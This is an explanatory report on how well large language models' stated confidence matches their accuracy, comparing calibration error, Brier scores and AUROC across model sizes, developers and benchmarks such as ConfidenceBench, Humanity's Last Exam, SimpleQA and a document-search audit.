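From ARC to TruthfulQA, ECE rose by about as much as accuracy fell. Gemma 3 4B lost 31 points of accuracy and its ECE rose by 0.32, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 25 points and its ECE rose by 0.24. For the two largest models, ECE rose by slightly less than accuracy fell, which suggests that they lowered their confidence a little on the harder questions, by perhaps three points when a well-calibrated model would have lowered it by 13 or 22. Tested only on ARC, Qwen2.5 14B would look almost perfectly calibrated, but its calibration error on TruthfulQA is more than five times as large.

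Larger models usually have lower ECE on a given set of questions, but this improvement doesn't carry over to harder ones. People tend to use more capable models for harder work, and if the questions get harder as the models improve, accuracy and overconfidence may both stay the same.

People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Their overconfidence grows with difficulty and can turn into underconfidence on easy tests. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models for this effect, with preregistered analyses. Averaged over all question sets, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answer and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic questions from a law school admission test. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them,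 they were consistently underconfident, except for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the study. The researchers attribute this exception to its much lower parameter count.

The same mechanism explains the underconfidence. Once accuracy rises above the confidence a model usually states, further growth widens the gap again, with confidence now too low. ECE therefore need not settle at zero as models improve. It reaches a minimum where accuracy matches the usual confidence, and that point depends on the questions. Michael and colleagues mention a simple explanation from research on people, that difficulty directly affects accuracy while confidence is a noisy signal that responds only partly. Model size seems to work in a similar way, affecting accuracy first and confidence much less.

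### Tests in which accuracy cannot rise

Michael and colleagues also built a question set, LifeEval, that blocks the accuracy effect altogether. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model predicts the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers can calculate the best possible score. It averages 56.8% over the set, and more knowledge or better reasoning can't raise a model above it.

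With accuracy capped, the larger of two Llama models did worse:

| Model | Average score | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Hard-easy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.941 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.874 |

The 70-billion-parameter model's score rose by 5 points, but its stated confidence rose by 12. Its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its average score, so it was overconfident throughout the range.

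The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model has a lower ECE because its stated confidence happened to lie nearer its average score, not because its judgement was better. The last column gives the hard-easy coefficient, which is the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, where difficulty is one minus the best possible score on the question. A model whose confidence followed difficulty exactly would have a coefficient of 0. A model that guessed as well as possible but stated the same confidence for every question would have a coefficient of 1, because each extra point of difficulty would lower its accuracy by one point and so add one point of overconfidence. Both Llama models have coefficients close to 1, as they stated nearly the same confidence whether they had to be right within one year or within twenty.

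This comparison covers only two models from one family, and larger commercial chat models did not all follow the same pattern. GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.085 and a coefficient of 0.604 on the same questions, so its confidence responded somewhat to difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, Anthropic's smallest model at the time, had an ECE of 0.267 and a coefficient of 0.996.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, removed the accuracy effect in a different way. They asked each model for its confidence in every option, one at a time, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Each question has four options and one correct answer, so 25% of the rated options are correct for every model. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, all instruction-tuned and prompted in their normal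 chat format. The accuracy column comes from a separate run in which the models chose one option.

| Family and sizes (billions) | Accuracy when choosing | ECE over all options | Brier score over all options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 and 70 | 69.1% and 79.3% | 0.513 and 0.414 | 0.450 and 0.250 |
| Qwen3, 4 and 30 | 73.0% and 83.2% | 0.654 and 0.676 | 0.603 and 0.637 |
| Gemma 3, 4 and 27 | 58.1% and 74.5% | 0.713 and 0.677 | 0.695 and 0.646 |

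A model with more knowledge could still do better on this test by giving low confidence to the options it recognizes as wrong. A perfect model would state 100% for the correct option and 0% for the others, with an ECE of 0. The larger models did know more, since they were 10 to 16 points more accurate when they had to choose. But this had very little effect on stated confidence in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, where ECE changed by less than 0.04. Llama 3.1 improved clearly, but its larger model still had a Brier score of 0.250, worse than the 0.19 it would have scored by stating 25% for every option.

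These tests are less natural than ordinary question answering, since users rarely ask a model to rate options it would have rejected or to predict when a stranger will die. But they isolate the part of calibration that does not come from accuracy, and larger models have a small and uneven advantage in that part.

### Families whose confidence does fall

Some evidence shows larger models stating lower confidence. Yang and colleagues saw average confidence drop beyond a certain size in some families, and *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) reports a sharp difference within one family. The models with 7 and 13 billion parameters stated about 99% confidence on average on both tasks tested, but the 70-billion-parameter model did not. The paper's summary describes the smaller models as severely overconfident and the largest as free of this problem.

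Gemma 3's results on MMLU-Pro give a rough measure of how much lower stated confidence contributes to better calibration. When a model is overconfident, accuracy plus ECE roughly equals its average stated confidence. This sum stayed at 0.95 to 0.96 from 1 to 12 billion parameters, so higher accuracy explains all of the improvement in calibration over that range. From 12 to 27 billion, accuracy rose by 6 points, from 60.7% to 66.7%, while ECE fell by 0.113, from 0.347 to 0.234, so nearly half of that improvement seems to come from lower confidence. Over the whole range from 1 to 27 billion, lower confidence accounts for about a tenth of the improvement.

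Models can thus state lower confidence, but a comparison of models with similar accuracy suggests that this depends more on the developer than on size. Tao and colleagues tested six models from six developers whose accuracies on MMLU-Pro were within two points of each other, so accuracy can explain little of the difference in their ECE.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
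| Grok 3 beta | 77.4% | 0.081 | 0.855 | 0.790 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 78.4% | 0.112 | 0.896 | 0.757 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | 0.119 | 0.901 | 0.755 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.7% | 0.131 | 0.918 | 0.727 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.176 | 0.967 | 0.748 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.5% | 0.177 | 0.962 | 0.721 |

All six date from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions may rank differently. ECE differs by almost 0.1 between the best and the worst, which is as much as it would fall for a model with constant confidence if accuracy rose by 10 points. The confidence level that accuracy climbs toward evidently differs between developers, and it probably depends largely on training choices.

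Tao and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from all 80 of their models. They argue that high accuracy does not guarantee reliable confidence, which is a separate ability that depends on architecture, training and prompting. Their leading example is the largest Qwen3 model in reasoning mode, which had the best confidence estimates of the top models they compared but, according to the text, an accuracy of only 67%. The paper's full results list a Qwen3 model of this size in reasoning mode at 88.0%, which would make it the most accurate in that comparison. The figures likely conflict because one counts unreadable replies as wrong and the other leaves them out, since reasoning models often ran out of space before giving an answer. The calibration results cover only readable replies. If 88.0% is the accuracy on those replies, the model's ECE of 0.025 is roughly what its higher accuracy would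 predict, and the example is weak evidence that the two abilities are separate.

Other models in the same results show more clearly that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better confidence estimates. GPT-4.1 was more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini (79.1% against 76.1%), but its ECE was slightly higher (0.176 against 0.168) and its AUROC was lower (0.748 against 0.765). Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had the highest accuracy, 91.5%, but an AUROC of only 0.578. Its ECE was fairly low (0.075) because it was right so often, but a user who relied on its stated confidence to find its remaining errors would have done little better than picking at random.

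### Does a larger model recognize its errors better?

AUROC measures more directly whether larger models assess themselves better. Shen et al. and Tao et al. both found it close to chance for the smallest models, while larger models in the same families reached about 0.7 on MMLU-Pro.

At larger sizes, the gains become irregular. Gemma 3's AUROC rose steadily with size under one protocol but hardly at all on ARC under the other. With the same prompt, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.509 on ARC and 0.640 on TruthfulQA, so its ability to flag errors depended on the kind of error. Among commercial models, GPT-4o had a lower AUROC than the smaller GPT-4o mini (0.706 against 0.740), although its accuracy was 12.5 percentage points higher. In Google's Gemini 1.5 range, AUROC rose from 0.614 for the smallest model to 0.687 for the middle one, then fell to 0.674 for the largest.

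On mathematics problems, the trend in one family even reversed. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) gives results for Qwen3 models as they were before the additional training that the paper proposes:

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 26.8% | 0.531 | 0.691 |
| 4 billion | 42.5% | 0.468 | 0.641 |
| 8 billion | 44.0% | 0.474 | 0.640 |

The smallest model separated its right and wrong answers best. Between 4 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy, ECE and AUROC all hardly changed. Each model was run only once, so the small differences may be noise, but AUROC dropped from 0.691 to 0.641, whereas on MMLU-Pro it rose from 0.584 to 0.691 between the same two sizes.

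*Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) reports a similar result from five model configurations, three question sets and nine ways of scoring a model's evaluation of its own answers. Accuracy grew with parameter count, but how well the scores ranked the answers stayed about the same. The most accurate model's scores did not rank answers best on any question set. These scores are not quite the same as the confidence a model states in its reply, so the result supports the pattern for stated confidence but does not prove it.

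Yang and colleagues instead measured resolution, the part of the Brier score that depends on how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. Resolution was generally low because most models gave nearly all their answers similar confidence scores.

Part of the irregularity may come from a change in the kinds of errors models make as they grow. A small model gets many questions wrong that are plainly beyond it, and those errors should be the easiest to flag. A larger model gets these questions right, and more of its remaining errors are wrong answers that look convincing. Its right and wrong answers are then harder to tell apart, so its AUROC could stay level or fall even if its self-assessment on any given question had improved. This could explain why GPT-4o scores lower than GPT-4o mini. To check, researchers would have to compare the two models' confidence on the questions that both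 get wrong, which overall AUROC figures do not allow.

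## How well calibrated are the largest models of 2026?

The best large models of 2026 can state useful confidence, and two of them did about as well as a person on a benchmark built to test this. But none is well calibrated in general. The same model's average confidence can match its accuracy almost exactly on one set of questions and exceed it by 15 points on another, because its confidence changes much less than its accuracy does. On expert questions written to defeat language models, the leading models still had calibration errors above 30 points in early 2026.

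### Scoring the confidence itself

The most direct test is ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*. The first author wrote 200 questions with four options each, without help from a language model, and the group keeps them private so that they can't leak into training data. There are 50 questions of each of four kinds:

- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table.
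- Calculations in which a single rounding slip leads to a plausible wrong option.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter novel.
- "Unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

The prompt asks for an answer and a whole-number confidence rating from 0 to 100, and explains that 25 means a random guess among the four options. Fifteen models answered every question three times. The researchers replaced each refusal or unreadable reply with a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving these out would have favoured models that refuse hard questions.

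The main measure is the Brier score, on which lower is better. The baseline is a guesser who picks at random and honestly says 25%. That guesser is right a quarter of the time, so the expected score is

0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1406 + 0.0469 = 0.1875.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, and five of the fifteen models did worse than the honest guesser.

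The baseline can mislead because it ignores a model's accuracy. A model that always states its own accuracy, *a*, as its confidence scores *a* × (1 − *a*). At 75% accuracy that is also 0.1875, so a model with accuracy above 75% can beat the baseline without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Comparing each model with this constant forecast is more informative. Opus 4.6 was right 76.0% of the time, which gives a constant-forecast score of 0.182, and its actual score was more than 40% lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, which gives a constant-forecast score of 0.143, and its actual score was a little over 25% lower. The two models tied because Gemini answered more questions correctly, while Opus's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

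The differences among the top scores are too small to support a ranking. Scores varied by about 0.01 between runs, and there was only one human volunteer. With 200 questions, an accuracy of 76% has a standard error of about three percentage points.

The design also makes part of the task easy. Nearly all the models did well on the calculations, and the unknowable questions are recognizable, so a model can earn much of its score by stating high confidence on the calculations and 25% on the unknowable questions, without judging individual answers. The strongest models did state 25% on the unknowable questions, but they were right far more than a quarter of the time. Clues in the options probably helped them guess, and their stated confidence did not reflect this.

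### Larger and smaller models from the same developer

ConfidenceBench includes larger and smaller models from three developers. The table compares them in pairs, with the larger model first. The fourth column gives the score each model would get if it always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| Models | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant forecast | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Flash-Lite | 82.7%, 55.3% | 0.103, 0.367 | 0.143, 0.247 | 0.086, 0.344 |
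| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash | 69.4%, 60.6% | 0.213, 0.227 | 0.212, 0.239 | 0.198, 0.188 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 76.0%, 69.0% | 0.103, 0.145 | 0.182, 0.214 | 0.069, 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 74.5%, 70.8% | 0.149, 0.183 | 0.190, 0.207 | 0.141, 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 67.3%, 57.8% | 0.191, 0.251 | 0.220, 0.244 | 0.124, 0.169 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano | 76.6%, 70.5% | 0.117, 0.133 | 0.179, 0.208 | 0.067, 0.083 |

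The larger model had the lower Brier score in all six pairs, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that scale predicts calibration. Much of the advantage comes from higher accuracy, as it does among the smaller open models. Opus 4.6's Brier score was 0.042 lower than Sonnet 4.6's, and the constant forecast's score was 0.032 lower. Between the two Gemini 2.5 models, the constant forecast improved by more than the actual score did, so the larger model's confidence was no more informative than the smaller one's. The larger model had the higher ECE in two of the pairs.

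For the Gemini 3.1 pair, by contrast, accuracy accounts for about 0.10 of the 0.26 gap in Brier score, and Flash-Lite's stated confidence accounts for the rest. Flash-Lite stated either about 25% or more than 80% confidence in nearly all its answers, with little relation to whether they were right.

GPT-5 Nano did almost as well as GPT-5, but the comparison is less exact because Nano gave no usable answer to 18.7% of the questions, the highest rate of any model. Most refusals by OpenAI's models were on word lookups, where the models declined to reproduce copyrighted text. A refusal scores 0.1875 on average, which is much better than a confident error.

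Moving to a newer release improved calibration about as much as moving to a larger model. Anthropic's Opus models improved from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103 over three releases, and its Sonnet models from 0.251 to 0.183 to 0.145. Sonnet 4.6 roughly matched the earlier, larger Opus 4.5. Flash-Lite was an exception, doing far worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

OpenAI had reported the same advantage for larger models two years earlier. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that trainers wrote to make GPT-4 answer incorrectly. The researchers asked each model for its best guess and its confidence as a percentage. GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini, but all four consistently overstated their confidence.

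Higher accuracy alone could explain this, as it did for most of the open models. In the benchmark's main run, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o mini 8.6%, while o1-preview answered 42.7% correctly and o1-mini 8.1%.

Wei and colleagues also measured confidence by asking each question 100 times and taking the share of replies that gave the most frequent answer. For o1-preview, this share roughly matched accuracy, so it was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence.

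*Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) repeated the stated-confidence test with Chinese questions and included Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, whose sizes are published. Their calibration improved with each increase in size, from 3 to 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Every model tested was overconfident whenever it stated more than 50% confidence.

### The same confidence on easy and hard work

People often ask a model to find an answer in a pile of documents, rather than giving it a complete question as benchmarks do. In September 2026, Sánchez tested the flagship models of six developers on this kind of work in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. The models acted as analysts and used tools to search and read an invented collection of finance and insurance documents. Each of the 41 questions was designed to require two to five linked lookups, such as finding which version of a fund's rules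 applied on a certain date, then the relevant clause, then the fund's current value.

Each model answered every question three times under each of two conditions. In the "clean" condition the folder held only the documents needed to answer the question, and in the "buried" condition it held the whole collection. The models had to return an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files they had used. Five of the six also took a short quiz on reading charts and tables from images, which was easy for most of them.

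The table gives average stated confidence followed by accuracy, in percent. The averages for the document questions are weighted by the size of each confidence group in the audit. They exclude the 14 buried answers that had no stated confidence, all of which were wrong.

| Model | Chart quiz | Clean documents | Buried documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.9, 97.1 | 98.5, 82.9 | 97.7, 78.9 |
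| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.3, 97.1 | 91.8, 89.4 | 88.2, 80.5 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | – | 91.5, 89.4 | 88.9, 81.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 89.9, 96.1 | 92.4, 87.0 | 85.1, 74.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 97.8, 84.3 | 99.9, 85.2 | 93.8, 72.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 93.6, 95.1 | 95.6, 82.9 | 94.5, 74.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in all three settings. On the quiz, it was almost perfectly calibrated. On the documents, nearly all its answers fell in the 90 to 100 confidence group, where it stated about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Its accuracy was 18 points lower on the buried documents than on the quiz.

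Claude Fable 5 used more confidence levels and was close to calibrated on the clean documents. In its highest-confidence group, it stated 94.5 and was right 94.8% of the time. But its average confidence also stayed near 90 throughout, so it was about 8 points underconfident on the quiz and 8 points overconfident on the buried documents. It did well on the clean documents partly because their difficulty happened to match its usual confidence.

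Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tied for the best score on ConfidenceBench, stated 99.9% confidence on the clean documents and was right 85.2% of the time. The difference in questions probably matters, because ConfidenceBench includes questions that plainly can't be answered, while a search that ends at the wrong document still produces something that looks like an answer.

On the buried documents, Qwen3.8-Max was more overconfident than Fable 5, but its confidence was more useful for finding errors. All ten answers it gave with less than 60% confidence were wrong, and 93% of those it gave with at least 90% confidence were right. If answers in the same confidence group count as ties, its AUROC was about 0.85, compared with 0.70 for Fable 5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These values are rough because each is based on 23 to 32 errors and ignores differences in confidence within a group.

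Some searches were cut short, which also complicates the comparison. Fable 5 used up its search budget on 55% of the buried questions and had to answer with what it had found, which may have made it easier for the model to recognize doubtful answers. GPT-5.6 Sol ran out on 20%, and the others rarely or never did.

### How the marking affects overconfidence

Sánchez reports that 120 of the 167 wrong answers to the buried questions (72%) came with a confidence of at least 80%. A provisional rescoring lowered this share to about 50%. Sánchez warns against quoting either figure without naming the scoring and the set of answers used. High-confidence errors were common under every method the audit tried, but their exact share varied.

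The first figure depends on a program that looked for the expected answer inside the model's reply. It sometimes marked a correct reply wrong because of its form, for example when the model wrote "$8.4M" and the key said "$8.4 million". Accepting such equivalents changed 46 answers from wrong to right, about 3% of all answers in the test. Two of the 41 questions were also faulty, and a third question required a detail it didn't ask for. This favoured the three developers whose models included the detail anyway.

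A right answer marked wrong makes a model look more overconfident than it is. Correcting accuracy by about three points would still leave most of GPT-5.6 Sol's 16-point gap on the clean documents, unless the marking errors were concentrated in its answers. The same correction could erase Fable 5's gap of about two points. Even without marking errors, there are so few questions that each accuracy figure has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, so the audit cannot show whether Fable 5 or GLM-5.3 is better calibrated.

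### Questions selected because models fail them

Faulty answer keys matter even more on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025. Its organizers admitted questions only if leading models of the time could not answer them, apart from lucky guesses. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. They measured calibration error by squaring the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaging the squares and taking the root, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.

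In the first results, GPT-4o was right 2.7% of the time and had a calibration error of 89 points. The reasoning model o3-mini was right 13.4% of the time, with an error of 80. DeepSeek-R1 was right 8.5% of the time and had the lowest error of the eight models, 73. Part of the high error comes from selecting questions that keep accuracy close to zero, because the error then nearly equals whatever confidence the model usually states.

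Later models did better, and a corrected version of the test shows how much of the remaining error came from faulty questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba confirmed 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. The table gives accuracy and calibration error on the text-only questions before and after the repairs.

| Model | Original: accuracy, error | Corrected: accuracy, error |
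|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0%, 40 | 46.8%, 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4%, 45 | 43.3%, 36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4%, 56 | 48.2%, 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0%, 55 | 38.8%, 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9%, 56 | 36.4%, 46 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0%, 66 | 38.2%, 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9%, 73 | 29.0%, 63 |

Correcting the questions raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points and lowered calibration error by 7 to 10. Some answers that had looked like confident mistakes were correct. Calibration error remained large after the corrections, and accuracy doesn't fully explain how it differs between models. Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking were equally accurate on the original questions, but their calibration errors were 55 and 66. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard of August 2025, two models with accuracies of 20.3% and 21.6% had calibration errors of 34 and 72.

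Average stated confidence can be at most roughly the sum of accuracy and calibration error. On the original questions, that sum fell from 85 for Opus 4.5 to 79 for Opus 4.6, so the newer model probably stated lower confidence, and it also got more answers right. Gemini 3 Pro's sum was 96. Scale AI's figures for February 2026, listed in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, show a similar difference between Gemini and Opus. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 45.9% and an error of 50, for a sum of 96, while Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 34.4% and an error of 46, for a sum of 80.

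Accuracy has kept rising since, which narrows the gap between stated confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays the same. In Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* results, Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 55.5%, with Claude Opus 5 just behind.

A low calibration error also would not show that a model rarely makes things up. Phan and colleagues treat high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, meaning confident invention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model could invent every answer, state 0% confidence each time and have no calibration error. A model that was always right but always stated 0% confidence would have the maximum error.

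### Does the developer matter more than size?

The ranking of developers' flagship models depends on the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for first on ConfidenceBench but was among the most overconfident on the document questions. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had the highest raw confidence score in *Certainty robustness* (2026), with 13,795 compared with 8,543 for GPT-5.2 and 7,876 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The score is positive when a model expresses more confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored −1,785. But on Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error was 11 points higher than GPT-5.2's.

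Anthropic's recent top models did well on all three tests that included them, largely because they state somewhat lower confidence. But on ConfidenceBench, its older Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 did worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%.

Brier scores can depend a lot on choices other than model size. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model in ConfidenceBench, had a better score than every Claude model except Opus 4.6 and every Gemini model except 3.1 Pro Preview. The gap between Google's 3.1 models was far larger than any gap between the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

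In the 2024 SimpleQA results, GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's small Claude 3 Haiku knew about equally little, answering 8.6% and 5.1% of the questions correctly. But Haiku declined to answer 75.3% of the questions and got 19.6% wrong, while GPT-4o mini declined 0.9% and got 90.5% wrong. Claude 3 Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, knew more and declined less often (39.6%). Declining to answer isn't the same as stating low confidence, but Haiku's results show that small models can act on their uncertainty when their developer trains them to.

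## Why do models of every size keep saying 80 to 100 percent?

Language models usually state a confidence between 80% and 100%, choosing from a few round numbers. Both 3-billion-parameter models and the largest commercial systems do this, even on questions they mostly get wrong. Preference training probably raises the numbers, because it tends to reward confident replies. Other proposed explanations are the text that models learn from, a bias toward their own answers, a link between confidence and commitment, and particular components inside the models. The training text most likely explains why the numbers are round. The best evidence on why they are high suggests that stated confidence reflects how committed a model is to its answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. If so, there is little reason to expect lower numbers from larger models.

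### A handful of round numbers

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues plotted the confidence that four models stated on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Most values were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and accuracy was far below the stated confidence.

Newer models do much the same. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on 1,000 questions from the knowledge test MMLU, 1,319 GSM8K problems and 817 TruthfulQA questions. The prompt asked for confidence as a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). The table shows averages over the three sets.

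| Model | Most frequent value | Share of replies with that value | Share with the three most frequent values | Different values used | Accuracy at the most frequent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 79% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 85% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 76% |
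| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 79% |

The scale has 101 possible values, and none of the six models used more than 28 of them. Each model's accuracy at the confidence value it stated most often was also lower than that value.

Dai and Wang summarize the clustering with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its replies over the available values. If p is the share of replies with a given value, then

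entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p), summed over all values.

The entropy of a model's stated confidence is 0 bits if it always gives the same number, 1 bit if it gives two numbers equally often, and log₂(101), or 6.66 bits, if it gives all 101 values from 0 to 100 equally often. The paper reports 0.95 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.88 bits for Llama 4 Maverick, and values in between for the other four models. Taken at face value, Gemini's stated confidence varied about as much as if it had given only two numbers, equally often.

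Some of the published figures are inconsistent with each other. Gemini gave one value in 68.4% of replies, the next two most common values in a combined 23.7%, and other values in the remaining 7.9%. Any distribution with those shares has an entropy of at least 1.37 bits, but the paper reports 0.95. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, which is too high. Gemini was right 79% of the time when it stated 100 and 78% of the time overall, so its wrong answers got a 100 nearly as often as its right ones. With that many ties, the AUROC could not exceed about 0.6.

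Another oddity is that, for all six models, the gap between the most frequently stated confidence and the accuracy at that confidence grows by exactly four points from MMLU to GSM8K, and by exactly four more from GSM8K to TruthfulQA. Separate measurements would rarely agree so closely, so another group needs to confirm the exact numbers, especially those for entropy and discrimination.

The clustering also appears outside this paper. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found a more extreme case, in which Google's Gemma 4 31B stated 100 on more than 98% of a set of difficult science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. The four models that answered these questions without reasoning first each got at most 49.4% of them right. The seven smaller models that Cacioli tested, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, stated at least 95% in about nine out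 of ten readable replies.

### How little size changes the clustering

Dai and Wang's test includes two pairs of models, each from a single family. All four are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. The smaller Qwen3 model uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, and the larger uses 22 billion of 235 billion. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick have 109 and 400 billion parameters in total, but both use 17 billion at a time, so the Llama pair is a weaker test of size.

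The larger model was slightly less repetitive in both pairs. The larger Qwen3 model gave its three most frequent values in 88.6% of replies, compared with 90.3% for the smaller one. It used 19 different values instead of 15, and its most frequent value was 95 instead of 100. The larger Llama 4 model gave its three most frequent values in 78.2% of replies, compared with 81.5% for the smaller one, and used 28 different values instead of 24. The most frequent value was 90 for both. The share differed by 2 to 3 percentage points between sizes and by 7 to 12 points between families, so the developer seems to matter more than size here too.

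The gap between stated confidence and accuracy narrowed in the larger Qwen3 model mostly because it was more accurate. The smaller model was right 71% of the time when it gave 100, and the larger one was right 83% of the time when it gave 95. Of the 17 points by which the gap narrowed, 12 came from higher accuracy and 5 from lower stated confidence.

### What happens on a different scale

If a model first judged how likely its answer was to be right and then converted that judgement to the scale in the prompt, changing the scale should change the numbers but not the judgement. Dai and Wang changed the scale in three ways.

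In the simplest test, the scale still started at 0 but ended at 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The researchers divided each rating by the scale's maximum to make the results comparable, and they added Llama 3 8B to the six main models. The 0–20 scale worked best for all seven. Compared with 0–100, it lowered ECE by 0.02 to 0.04 in the six main models, and the reduction was nearly the same for the smaller and larger model in each family. On the MMLU questions, the share of GPT-5.2's ratings that were multiples of five fell from 94.2% to 61.3%.

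Dai and Wang's main evidence for the 0–20 scale is the M-ratio, a measure from research on human perception. It compares how well a person's confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well it could, given the person's performance on the task. A ratio of 1 means the confidence loses no information. Averaged over the seven models, the ratio was 0.82 on the 0–20 scale and 0.76 on the 0–100 scale. This is weak support for switching scales. Kumaran notes that researchers typically apply the measure behind this ratio to two-choice tasks, while these question sets include four-option questions and open mathematics problems. The doubts about the paper's AUROC figures also apply to the M-ratio, because both describe the same ability.

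Changing the scale to 60 to 100 made the problem worse. The prompt defined 60 as no confidence at all, so a model had to spread all its judgements over 40 points. Instead, the models crowded closer to 100. The middle 90% of Qwen3 30B's replies covered only 3.1% of the available range, a little over one point. GPT-5.2's expected calibration error (ECE) doubled from 0.08 to 0.16.

The researchers also used ranges with unusual limits, such as 0 to 73 and 3 to 38. About one number in five between 3 and 38 is a multiple of five, but the models still chose a multiple of five in 58% to 68% of replies. They also often gave numbers clearly outside the range. Qwen3 30B did so in 21.2% of replies and Qwen3 235B in 14.8%, while Llama 4 Scout did so in 15.4% and Maverick in 12.9%. The larger model in each pair stayed within the limits more often, but its preference for round numbers was only about three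 to six points weaker.

### Habits learned from text

The oldest of the four explanations is that models imitate people. Xiong and colleagues noticed that the models' preference for high multiples of five resembled the way people talk about confidence, and suggested that the models might be copying it. Dai and Wang similarly argue that models asked for any number tend to produce a round one, because round numbers are common in their training text.

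When the models were about to state their confidence on a 0–100 scale, multiples of five held 92.4% of the probability among the five most likely next tokens for Llama 4 Maverick and 94.1% for Qwen3 235B. These probabilities closely matched how often the models actually wrote round numbers.

That match adds little, because a model set to write its most likely number will write round numbers when they are the most likely. The check shows that the model's probabilities favor round numbers, but not that this preference came from the training text. To test that, researchers would have to count how often each number appears in the text, or change the text and retrain the model. Neither paper does this.

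Imitation of human writing explains why models choose round numbers better than it explains why they choose high ones. 10, 25 and 50 are also round, so a preference for round numbers alone would give a model no reason to avoid them. People may mostly mention a percentage when they feel sure, which would teach models to state high ones, but Xiong and colleagues offer this kind of imitation as a possibility and don't test it.

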